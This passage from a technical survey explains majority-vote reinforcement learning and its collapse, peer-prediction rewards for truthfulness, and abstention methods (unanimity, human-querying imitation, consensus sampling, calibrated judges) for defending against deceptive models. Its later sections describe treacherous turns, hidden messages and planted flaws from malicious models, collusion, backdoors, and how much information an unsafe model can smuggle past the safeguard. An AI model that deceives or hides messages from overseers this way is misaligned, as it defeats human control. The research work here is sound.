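2. Extract the final answer from each response and take the most frequent one as the label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every response whose answer matches the label, and 0 to the rest.
4. Update the policy so that rewarded responses become more likely, then repeat with the new policy.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, this raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 46.7% to 83.4%. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) note in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that, in the same experiments, the majority answer among 64 samples was right on 66.4% of the problems before training and 85.2% afterwards. A single response from the trained model was therefore more reliable than the vote that had supplied its first labels, so the model had learned to do more than repeat its old majority answers.

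Some of this gain may come from memory. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the same model, given 60% of each problem's text, could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. But Llama-3.1-8B also improved under majority-vote training, from 48.6% to 63.7%.

### Wrong labels, mostly right rewards

The method also worked on AIME 2024, a much harder test, where most of the labels were wrong at first. Early in one run, only 37% of the majority labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose the right answer to a question is 7 and the policy gives these ten answers:

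| Answer | Responses | Reward from the majority label | Reward from the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Seven other numbers, once each | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The label, 12, is wrong, but seven of the ten responses still get the correct reward. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". It happens often when wrong answers are scattered, and the untrained model's most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions. When the label is right, every reward is right, so for 92% of all rewards to be right, about 87% must have been right on the questions with wrong labels.

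This doesn't fully explain why training helps. In the example, the three wrong rewards matter most because they favour 12 over 7. Whenever the majority label is wrong, the checker rejects every correct response, so its false-negative rate is 100% and the measure $J$ from Rad and colleagues cannot be positive; here it is −0.22. A policy trained on this question alone would learn to answer 12.

### Errors that cancel across a batch

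Each training step normally adds up the weight changes from many questions and applies the sum to the policy's shared weights. Wilson and colleagues found that at batch sizes of 64 to 128, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on that question. A wrong label therefore does little harm, even on its own question, unless errors on many questions push the weights in the same direction.

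To test this, they stored a compressed copy of each response's gradient, the change in the model's parameters that would make that response more likely. An update is a weighted sum of these gradients, and the rewards determine the coefficients. They could therefore calculate the update that any reward would have produced from the same responses.

Even two updates based on gold labels differ substantially if they come from different questions. The researchers corrected for this by splitting the questions into halves and measuring agreement between gold updates, between majority updates, and between gold and majority updates. After the correction, the similarity between the expected majority and gold updates was between 1.00 and 1.01 on all five models, where 1 means the same direction and values above 1 reflect sampling error.

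Their formula gives the size of the part that does not cancel. Let $B$ be the number of questions in a batch and $\varepsilon$ the share with a wrong majority label. The sideways part of the update, relative to the length of the gold update, is $R_\perp$, where

$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

Here $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the error and the gold gradient on a single question. The quantity $\rho_e$ measures how far the errors on different questions point the same way, and $\rho_g$ measures this for the gold gradients. The two factors containing $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ have the same form as the factor in the effective number of evaluators, with questions in place of evaluators.

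Suppose half of the labels are wrong, $s_e = s_g$ and $\rho_g = 0.02$, close to the measured value. If the errors are not aligned with each other ($\rho_e = 0$), the update is about 16° from the gold direction with a batch of 256 questions and only 3° with a batch of 10,000. If the errors are as well aligned as the gold gradients, the angles are 28° and 27°, and no batch size can reduce them much further. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the measured alignment of majority-vote errors was about as low as that of a random reward.

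Wilson and colleagues also took correct rewards and flipped some of them, either at random or by a common rule that rejected the longest correct responses and accepted the shortest wrong ones. The table shows the similarity to the gold direction on Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

| Share of rewards flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

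Random flips shrink the expected update by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$, just as they shrink the majority among preference labels, but they don't change the update's direction. When 30% of the rewards were instead flipped according to length, the update pointed slightly away from the gold direction.

Majority-vote errors behaved like the random flips. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority label and at least one correct response, and the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Twenty training steps later, the model's majority answer had become correct on 13 of 66 difficult test problems where it had been wrong, about three times as many as would be expected from resampling alone.

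Wilson and colleagues stress that this result holds at each point they measured, but does not mean that the two kinds of training end in the same place. After 20 steps, the 64-sample majority accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with gold labels. The small errors left over from each step were slightly aligned, so they accumulated a little faster than random ones would. The training runs used only one model and lasted 26 steps. The researchers expect majority labels to fail where many questions lead to the same misconception, which their mathematics problems mostly don't.

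### Collapse

Longer runs went much worse. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on majority labels worked as well as training on correct answers. Later, the measured reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of correct rewards in one of these runs dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. The team tuned the training settings extensively, but even with the most stable combination, training collapsed after around 1,000 steps.

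Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which the accuracy of the policy's responses fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the training reward rose. Damage can also begin without a drop in average accuracy. In a third study, three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, yet their single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose.

He and colleagues explain the collapse with a theorem about a single question. If the most common answer gets a reward of 1 and all others get 0, the best policy under a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Each later round starts from the new policy and multiplies the odds again. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts with a probability of 30% rises to 54%, 76%, 90% and 96% in four rounds. Its probability approaches 1 whether or not it is correct.

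The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update increases its share. Real updates move only part of the way to the best policy in each round. The penalty applies to the distance from the latest policy, and if it applied to the distance from the original model instead, the majority answer's share in this example would stop at 54%.

A theorem about one question also leaves out the influence of other questions, which Wilson and colleagues found to be dominant. Small experiments by He and colleagues, which rewarded confident responses instead of majority ones, showed both effects. When the researchers trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, its answer changed between right and wrong on only three. But training on any one of six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers led the model to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong.

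Over 600 steps, majority-vote training never collapsed with 128 problems or fewer and consistently collapsed with 512 or more. Even training on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the majority labels were wrong improved accuracy on other tests. Wilson and colleagues had expected errors to build up when a policy sees the same questions repeatedly, as it does with a small training set. One likely reason they did not is that once all the responses to a question agree, they earn the same reward, so an algorithm that compares responses to the same question gets no further training signal from it. Zuo and colleagues trained on at most 500 problems and made only ten passes through the largest set, which may be why their gains lasted.

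### Gold labels, proofs and stabilisers

Many proposed remedies try to extract more information from the votes. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate two sources of error in a majority label. The first is chance, because the policy gives only a limited number of responses. The second is that the policy's most common answer may be wrong, which more samples cannot correct. They conclude that this second error is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision. Their method therefore addresses the first, by making smaller updates where the vote looks unreliable. It matched or beat the strongest alternative in 24 of 30 tests.

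*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes a stricter method that accepts a majority answer as correct only when the consensus is strong, and also uses negative labels to rule answers out. This should reduce the noise from weak majorities, but not from a large majority that is wrong. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that, without an external signal, stabilisers in general delay collapse but cannot correct a consensus that is systematically wrong.

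A few gold labels can do so, if the developer chooses the questions well. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, allowed themselves gold labels for 20% of the training questions. Two small classifiers learn from the labels bought so far. One estimates whether a majority label is right, and the other estimates how much a gold label would change the rewards. The method buys gold labels for the doubtful questions where it expects the largest change, and drops the other doubtful questions from training. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests for three sizes of Qwen3:

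| Source of labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Gold for a random 20%, majority for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Gold for a chosen 20%, doubtful questions dropped | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| Gold for all | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Gold labels for a random 20% of the questions hardly helped, probably because wrong majority labels remained among the other 80%. Training on the random 20% alone worked better than adding the majority labels for the rest. Dropping doubtful questions therefore seems to matter about as much as choosing which gold labels to buy.

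A proof checker can replace people where a question has a precise formal version. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that submits the majority answer to Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. In one case, a model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training with correct answers. But software must first translate each question and answer into a formal statement, and Lean cannot check whether the translation is faithful. Of the answers that passed, 84.5% were correct.

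Even a poor checker can help if it brings in outside evidence. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes giving more weight to votes that a tool has verified, so that the most common answer can lose if it is wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 25–39% of the responses the checker approved were correct, yet weighted voting beat plain majority voting on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using the same checker to discard responses made the results worse.

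### Paying for reports that predict other reports

A reward for matching the majority gives an evaluator who notices something unusual a reason not to report it. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, avoids this by rewarding evaluators according to how well their reports predict the reports of others. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) analyses the original scheme for reports with two possible values.

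Suppose evaluators inspect a program and report that it is "sound" or "flawed". An evaluator who finds no flaw thinks there is a 90% chance that a colleague will also find none. One who finds a flaw thinks there is a 60% chance that a colleague will miss it. If evaluators were paid for matching a colleague's report, one who found a flaw would expect to earn more by reporting "sound".

Peer prediction instead converts each report into a forecast. A report of "sound" becomes a forecast that the colleague will report "sound" with probability $q = 0.9$, and a report of "flawed" becomes a forecast of $q = 0.6$. The scheme then pays for the forecast by a proper scoring rule, under which a forecast earns the most on average when it equals the true probability. One such rule, the Brier rule, pays

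$$2q - q^2 - (1-q)^2 \quad\text{or}\quad 2(1-q) - q^2 - (1-q)^2$$

depending on whether the colleague reports "sound" or "flawed":

| Evaluator's report | Colleague reports "sound" | Colleague reports "flawed" |
|---|---|---|
| "Sound" | 0.98 | −0.62 |
| "Flawed" | 0.68 | 0.28 |

If the colleague is honest, an evaluator who found a flaw can expect a reward of 0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.52 for reporting it and 0.34 for hiding it. An evaluator who found none can expect 0.82 for reporting "sound" and 0.64 for inventing a flaw. More generally, honesty by everyone is a strict equilibrium, meaning that an evaluator who lies while the others are honest can expect a lower reward. This requires that each evaluator's observation carries information about the others', and that the scheme's designer knows probabilities such as the 90% and 60% above.

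Honest reporting is not the only equilibrium. If all the evaluators report "sound" without looking at the program, each earns 0.98, whereas honest evaluators earn 0.78 on average, and no evaluator can gain by being the only one to report a flaw. Kong and colleagues show that in this two-report setting, a carefully chosen scoring rule and a small change to the scheme can make the honest equilibrium more rewarding than any other.

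Later schemes pay for the mutual information between two people's reports, which measures how much one reveals about the other. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) explains why this encourages honesty: distorting a report cannot add information to it. Evaluators who always report "sound" reveal nothing and earn nothing. But if all evaluators swap the two labels, their reports are as informative as honest ones. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, for a large class of schemes whose designer does not know the probabilities in advance, honest reporting can never earn strictly more than certain equilibria of this kind. The same ambiguity is why agreement rates alone cannot distinguish 80% accuracy from 20%.

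People may not respond to the incentives as the theory predicts. Kong and colleagues cite an online experiment in which participants told the truth more often for a flat fee than for peer-prediction payments. The experiment favoured the flat fee, because nobody had told participants that honesty was an equilibrium and the task took little effort.

Even when the scheme works, an honest report can be wrong. The evaluators described earlier, who judge answers by how confident they sound, maximise their pay by faithfully reporting which answers sound confident. If one of them also knows the right answers, that evaluator still earns more by reporting which answers sound confident than which are right, because confidence predicts the others' reports.

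### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted the idea to evaluate and train language models. Several participant models answer the same question. Another model, called the expert although it may be far weaker, estimates how likely one participant's answer $A_t$ is, before and after reading another participant's answer $A_s$. The author of $A_s$ earns

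$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

summed over all participants $t$ and all experts. If reading $A_s$ raises the probability of $A_t$ from 10% to 20%, it earns $\ln 2 = 0.69$. The reasoning is that someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess the mistakes that others will make, while someone who got it wrong cannot help the expert predict a better answer.

Qiu and colleagues paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each question and trained on about 120,000 such pairs with DPO. The training restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious fine-tuning, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. In their evaluation tests, ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than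 the expert.

The first theorem shows that honesty is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward, if all the models share the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. A second theorem replaces this unrealistic condition with large, diverse groups of participants and experts. Suppose there are four possible answers, no answer changes the probability of another by more than a factor of ten, and the models' own probabilities for any answer also differ by at most that factor. To guarantee with 95% confidence that a model gains at most 0.1 by lying, the theorem requires about 3,600 participants and as many experts. The training experiment used four participants, so the evidence that small panels work is experimental.

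In both theorems, a model is honest if it gives the answer it actually holds, whether or not that answer is correct. If most participants learned the same misconception in pretraining, an answer that repeats it helps the expert predict the others' answers and can score well.

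## Using disagreement to abstain or to call a human

When models disagree, a system can also abstain, giving no answer and passing the case to a person. This relies on at least one model disagreeing when another is wrong. Under strict assumptions, abstaining rules out all wrong answers, even on cases unlike any in the training data.

### Answering only when every possible rule agrees

When several rules fit the same labels, ERM picks one of them. In *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) instead keep every candidate rule that fits. Under their unanimity principle, the system answers a new question only if all these rules give the same answer, and otherwise outputs "don't know".

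A system that answers only when all the candidate rules that fit the labels agree never gives a wrong answer, provided the true rule is among the candidates and every label is correct. The true rule then fits the labels, so any answer that all the fitting rules agree on is also the true rule's answer.

The proof makes no assumption about where the new question comes from, so this guarantee, unlike the bounds for ERM, holds even if an attacker chooses the question. No method that is always right can answer more questions, because when two rules that fit the data disagree on a question, either could be the true one.

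Khani and colleagues used the principle to translate questions about US geography into database terms. In a simple version, a rule gives each word a fixed set of terms, and the translation of a question collects the terms of its words. Suppose there are three labels:

| Question | Label |
|---|---|
| cities in Iowa | CITY, IOWA |
| cities in Ohio | CITY, OHIO |
| area of Iowa | AREA, IOWA |

Four rules fit the training examples, because CITY could come from "cities" or "in", and AREA from "area" or "of". All four translate "area of Ohio" as AREA, OHIO, so the system answers. They give four different translations of "cities of Ohio", so it abstains, although any English speaker could answer.

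One wrong label can break the guarantee. If the third label is mistakenly CITY, IOWA, every rule that fits the labels translates "area of Ohio" as CITY, OHIO, so the rules all agree on a wrong answer.

The same thing happens when the true rule is not among the candidates. In the real data, "largest" means longest when it describes a river and biggest when it describes a city, which no rule with fixed terms for each word can express. All the rules that fit correct labels for "river", "city" and "largest river" therefore map "largest city" to the longest city. Khani and colleagues dealt with this by giving terms to pairs of neighbouring words. Their system can also allow for wrong labels if the maximum number of errors is known, but it then keeps more rules and so answers fewer questions.

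With 600 labelled questions, the system fully translated 59% of 280 test questions and made no mistakes, even though the assumptions did not strictly hold. That is about 165 correct answers, so by the rule of three the error rate on the questions it answers could be up to 1.8%. The best conventional system at the time had 91.1% precision and recall, with no guarantee.

In the version the researchers used, infinitely many rules fit the labels, but checking two suitably random ones is enough. If any fitting rules disagree about a question, those two will almost certainly disagree as well. Two language models trained on the same labels are a much weaker check, because training tends to lead both to similar rules instead of drawing randomly from all the rules that fit. Panels of AI judges are unanimously wrong far more often than independent judges would be.

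### The price of never being wrong

Li, Littman and Walsh proposed a general framework for such learners in *Knows What It Knows* (2008). Questions arrive one at a time, in any order. The learner may say "I don't know" and then see the right answer, but any answer it gives must be right. The aim is to limit how often it says "I don't know".

The unanimity principle meets this standard when the list of candidate rules is finite. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one rule, so a learner with a million candidates gives this answer at most 999,999 times. A learner that must always answer can instead follow the majority of the remaining rules. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so a learner with a million candidates makes at most 19 mistakes.

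Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, study the cases between these extremes. If one mistake is allowed, the learner can follow the majority when fewer than 1,000 of the remaining rules disagree with it, and ask otherwise. Each question eliminates at least 1,000 rules, so the learner asks at most 1,000 times under this strategy. If the majority turns out to be wrong, fewer than 1,000 rules are left, and from then on the learner can ask whenever they are not unanimous. The worst case falls from 999,999 questions to about 2,000. This is very useful if mistakes do little harm, but no help if the one mistake could be irreversible.

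*Reliable prediction* discusses using such learners to predict human answers, with the system collecting more training data wherever its predictions would be unreliable.

### An imitator that asks when its models differ

People are often inconsistent, so one unexpected choice does not rule out a model of what they will do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) therefore assigns probabilities to models instead of eliminating them. Its learner chooses actions to imitate a human, and can ask the human to act instead. It begins with a list of models of the human, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the human acts.

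At each step it ranks the models by their current weight and takes seriously only those near the top. The model in position $n$ qualifies if

$$w_n \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} w_m$$

where $\alpha$ is a small number that the developer chooses. For each action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any qualifying model gives it, and takes the action with that probability. It uses whatever probability is left over to ask the human.

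For example, suppose one qualifying model assigns a 90% probability to the human choosing A and 10% to B, while another assigns 60% and 40%. The imitator then chooses A with probability 60% and B with probability 10%, and asks the human with the remaining 30%. If any qualifying model gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action unaided.

Let $\theta_t$ be the probability of asking at step $t$, $|A|$ the number of possible actions and $w$ the prior weight of the true model. Cohen and colleagues prove that

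$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\Big] \le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

The imitator queries the human less and less often, because an infinite sum can stay below a fixed limit only if its terms shrink. With probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, the true model always stays among the qualifying models. As long as it does, the imitator never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the human would. A further theorem limits the probability of any disaster that would have been very unlikely with the human in charge, provided the world's response to an action doesn't depend on who chose it.

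These results require the true model to be on the list and $\alpha$ to be well below that model's prior weight. Cohen and colleagues consider the first condition unrealistic in many settings, because a computer model of a person is never exact, and they give no general advice on estimating the prior weight.

They tested the method on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients, with 531,441 possible models of the agent and $\alpha = 10^{-14}$. Over 32,768 steps, of which about 12,300 called for a recommendation, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. But if all the models began with equal weight, the bound above is about $2\times10^{50}$. For a run of this length, the theorem on disasters would give a non-trivial bound only for events with a probability below roughly $e^{-6\times10^{19}}$ under the human.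 The proofs show that the relevant quantities shrink in the long run, but the only practical evidence is one small simulation.

### Does this deal with deceptive models?

A forum post about the result was titled *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Inner alignment concerns whether a trained system has adopted the goal it was trained for. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a later post from May 2021, describes one possible failure, a "treacherous turn", in which a system performs well during training and then competently pursues unwanted goals after deployment.

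The case for using disagreement to call a human is fairly strong if there is only one deceptive model. Suppose it copies the human perfectly until a certain date. No earlier test can distinguish it from the true model, but on that date the two models disagree. The system is then likely to ask the human, whose answer discredits the deceptive model. Ordinary retraining would correct the system only after it had misbehaved.

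Now suppose there are a million deceptive models, each with a different date. The imitator may then need a million questions, because each answer discredits only one of them. Cohen and colleagues describe a similar case, in which many models each differ from the truth at a single step and learning is very slow. The prior can cause a worse failure. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.001, and the deceptive models that each outweigh the true one together have 2,000 times its weight. The true model then does not qualify. If the models that do qualify all agree on a harmful action, the imitator takes it without asking. Reducing $\alpha$ would let the true model qualify, but dividing $\alpha$ by ten multiplies the bound on asking by a thousand.

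The method therefore handles deception only if the honest model starts with enough weight, and nobody knows whether neural network training gives it enough. Nobody can rank all the networks that fit a dataset, either. The method can fairly be called a "formal solution" for an idealised Bayesian learner, but not for a developer with a handful of trained networks.

### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that some models are safe but do not know which. They address harm that nobody can reliably find by inspecting an output, such as a secret message hidden in a picture or a planted flaw in a program. A language model can compute the probability that it would produce any given text, and their method relies on these probabilities.

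There are $k$ models, of which the developer assumes at least $s$ are safe, and up to $R$ rounds. In each round, the algorithm:

1. picks a model at random and draws a response from it;
2. looks up the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to that response;
3. returns the response with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all $k$.

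If no round returns a response, the algorithm abstains. With three models, two of them assumed safe, the third step gives:

| Response | Probability under each model | Average of two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely under one model only | 0.5, 0.000001, 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.167 | 6 in a million |
| Plausible to all three | 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.03 | 83% |

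The method can also reject the best answer. Kalai and colleagues accept this because a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one.

The chance that a round both draws a response and accepts it is the average of all $k$ probabilities times the acceptance rate, which is just the average of the $s$ smallest. That cannot exceed the average over the safe models, whichever those are, so an unsafe model can make a response less likely but cannot push it above this level. Over $R$ rounds,

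$$\text{risk} \le R \times \text{average risk of the } s \text{ safest models}$$

for any definition of an unsafe response. If two safe models would each plant a flaw once in a billion responses, then with 50 rounds the risk is at most 5 in 100 million. The bound is much less useful for common failures. Kalai (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, a talk about the method, gives the example of models with a 5% chance of being jailbroken, which a factor of ten would turn into a limit of 50%.

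Kalai and colleagues also bound how much hidden information an unsafe model can pass on. They show that it can affect only which of $R$ candidate responses from the safe models is released, or whether none is. With $R+1$ possible outcomes, it can pass on at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits, or about 5.7 bits for $R=50$ rounds. This limit applies to each response separately, so a thousand responses could carry about 5,700 bits, enough for a message of about 700 characters.

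How often the algorithm abstains depends on the overlap between models. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all responses, of the smaller of the two probabilities they assign to each response. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never give the same response. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the algorithm abstains with probability at most $0.9^R$ for $R$ rounds, which is about 0.5% for 50 rounds.

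Real models may overlap far less on long texts. Suppose two models each make 500 independent choices between equivalent wordings, and one picks the first wording 60% of the time and the other 40%. Their overlap is below 0.004%, so the algorithm will nearly always abstain, even though both models are harmless. The problem may be milder in practice, because a good language model tends to continue a text in the style in which it began. One suggestion in the paper is to let large models supply only short hints and have a small, trusted model write the response.

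The method gives no protection on a prompt where all the models are unsafe, such as a jailbreak that works on every model. A backdoor (hidden bad behaviour triggered by a secret phrase) is easier to stop, because an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than $k-s$ of the models.

### Removing the abstentions

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, object that consensus sampling abstains too often, and that malicious models can make this worse by giving good responses very low probabilities. Their version never abstains. If every round fails, it takes the rejected responses that came closest to acceptance and returns the one with the largest total probability under the $k-s$ models that assign it the highest probabilities.

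They tested both methods on simulated sets of models, with probabilities based on those of small Qwen models, and counted how often the response came from a safe model. The paper's "safe rate" counts an abstention as a failure. The table separates the two, with the share from unsafe models calculated as the remainder:

| Unsafe models | Original: safe / abstained / unsafe | New version: safe / unsafe |
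|---|---|---|
| A minority | 20% / 72% / 8% | 83% / 17% |
| Half | 16% / 73% / 12% | 81% / 19% |
| Colluding | 1% / 83% / 16% | 68% / 32% |

The new version is far more useful, and a larger share of the responses it gives come from safe models. But in two of the three situations it returns a response from an unsafe model about twice as often, which makes it worse for someone who adopted consensus sampling to avoid rare disasters. Which model a response came from is also an imperfect measure of safety, because a response from an unsafe model can be harmless if the safe models might well have written it too.

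The theoretical guarantee is weaker as well. The risk bound in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* has an extra term, which is the probability that every round fails multiplied by the risk of the fallback. Cui and colleagues treat this term as negligible, but the original method abstains exactly when every round fails, which happened in at least 72% of trials. With the same settings, the new version would use its fallback just as often.

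The fallback also gives weight to models that an attacker may control. Suppose the algorithm, with three models and two rounds, rejects both responses in the earlier table. The fallback compares the highest probability that any model gives to each response, and returns the response to which only one model gives a high probability. Kalai and colleagues had already proved that no method can abstain less than theirs without a higher worst-case risk, so some increase in that risk was unavoidable.

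### Trusting a judge only when it is confident

A developer can use human labels to decide when an AI judge that compares responses should abstain. In *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), a judge gives its verdict only if its confidence is above a threshold. The developer chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with the majority of human evaluators, and sets the threshold with a few hundred human labels.

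The procedure starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step. Suppose that at one threshold the judge answers 200 of 500 labelled cases and disagrees with people on 12. The observed rate is 6%, and the true rate is below about 8.8% with 90% confidence, so the threshold passes. At a lower threshold, the judge answers 300 cases and disagrees on 27. The upper limit is now about 11.5%, which is too high even though the observed rate of 9% is acceptable, so the procedure stops and keeps the last threshold that passed. It needs no union bound because it tests the thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. It can choose a bad threshold only if it passes the first bad one it reaches, which has a probability of at most 10%.

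This works with any measure of confidence, but a poor measure makes the judge abstain more often. Models tend to be overconfident about whether people will agree with them. Jung and colleagues therefore prompt the judge five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and average the resulting probabilities. On one dataset this reduced GPT-4-turbo's average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 22 to 10 percentage points.

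They also arrange judges in order of cost. Mistral-7B answers if it is confident enough, otherwise the case goes to GPT-3.5, then to GPT-4, and finally the system abstains. All three are old models by now, but the method does not depend on which judges it uses. *Trust or Escalate* reports what share of comparisons the system judged at each target:

| Target agreement with people | Summaries | Chatbot responses |
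|---|---|---|
| 70% | 96.0% | 100% |
| 80% | 77.9% | 79.1% |
| 85% | 67.6% | 63.2% |
| 90% | 55.7% | 48.1% |
| 95% | 28.9% | not reported |

GPT-4 alone agreed with people on about 78% of the chatbot comparisons. With a target of 90% agreement, people would have to judge about 520 of every 1,000 comparisons, in addition to the 500 labels used for calibration. In repeated trials on summaries, the system met this target about 91% of the time, as the theory predicts.

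The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on responses from some chatbots and tested on responses from others, the system still met its targets in more than 90% of trials, but at the 90% target it judged only 31.8% of the comparisons. This result is encouraging, but the theorem does not cover a change of chatbots. A policy trained against the judge would also move further from the calibration data than another ordinary chatbot does.

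The system tends to abstain on comparisons that people also find hard. On average, 81.5% of human evaluators sided with the majority on the comparisons it left out, compared with 90.2% on those it judged.

A judge that agrees with people is not necessarily correct. If the human majority is right on 90% of two-way comparisons and the judge matches it on 90%, the judge could be right on anywhere from 80% to 100% of them. Agreement and correctness differ more when people are easy to mislead. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, readers misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers about stories. A judge that matched their verdicts 90% of the time would be right on at most 51.5% of those answers. It might also be very confident, because it could predict which arguments would convince the readers.

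### Comparing the four methods

| Method | Main assumption | Cost of abstaining | Result of a shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | The true rule is a candidate, and the labels are right or have a known maximum number of errors | No answer, sometimes to easy questions | A unanimous wrong answer |
| Imitation | A true model of the human is on the list with enough prior weight | The human acts, often at first and then rarely | The human's mistakes, or an action that every qualifying model wrongly expects |
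| Consensus sampling | At least $s$ of the $k$ models are safe | No response, very often for long texts | A harmful response that all the models find likely |
| Calibrated judge | New cases resemble the calibration cases | People judge about half the cases at a 90% target | A confident verdict that repeats people's mistake |

Consensus sampling is the only one of the four methods that does not rely on human labels, so evaluators who prefer flattery cannot mislead it directly, though they can do so indirectly if all its models learned from such evaluators. An error that everyone shares does not make any of the methods abstain, nor does it trigger the logical alarm for disagreeing judges.

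Efforts to reduce abstention can make shared errors more likely. Kalai and colleagues note that models trained by different groups or methods are more likely to fail independently, but their outputs may also overlap very little. Training the models on the same data would probably increase the overlap, but it would also give them more of the same faults. If the abstention rate then falls, a developer cannot tell from that alone whether the models have become more reliable or only more alike.
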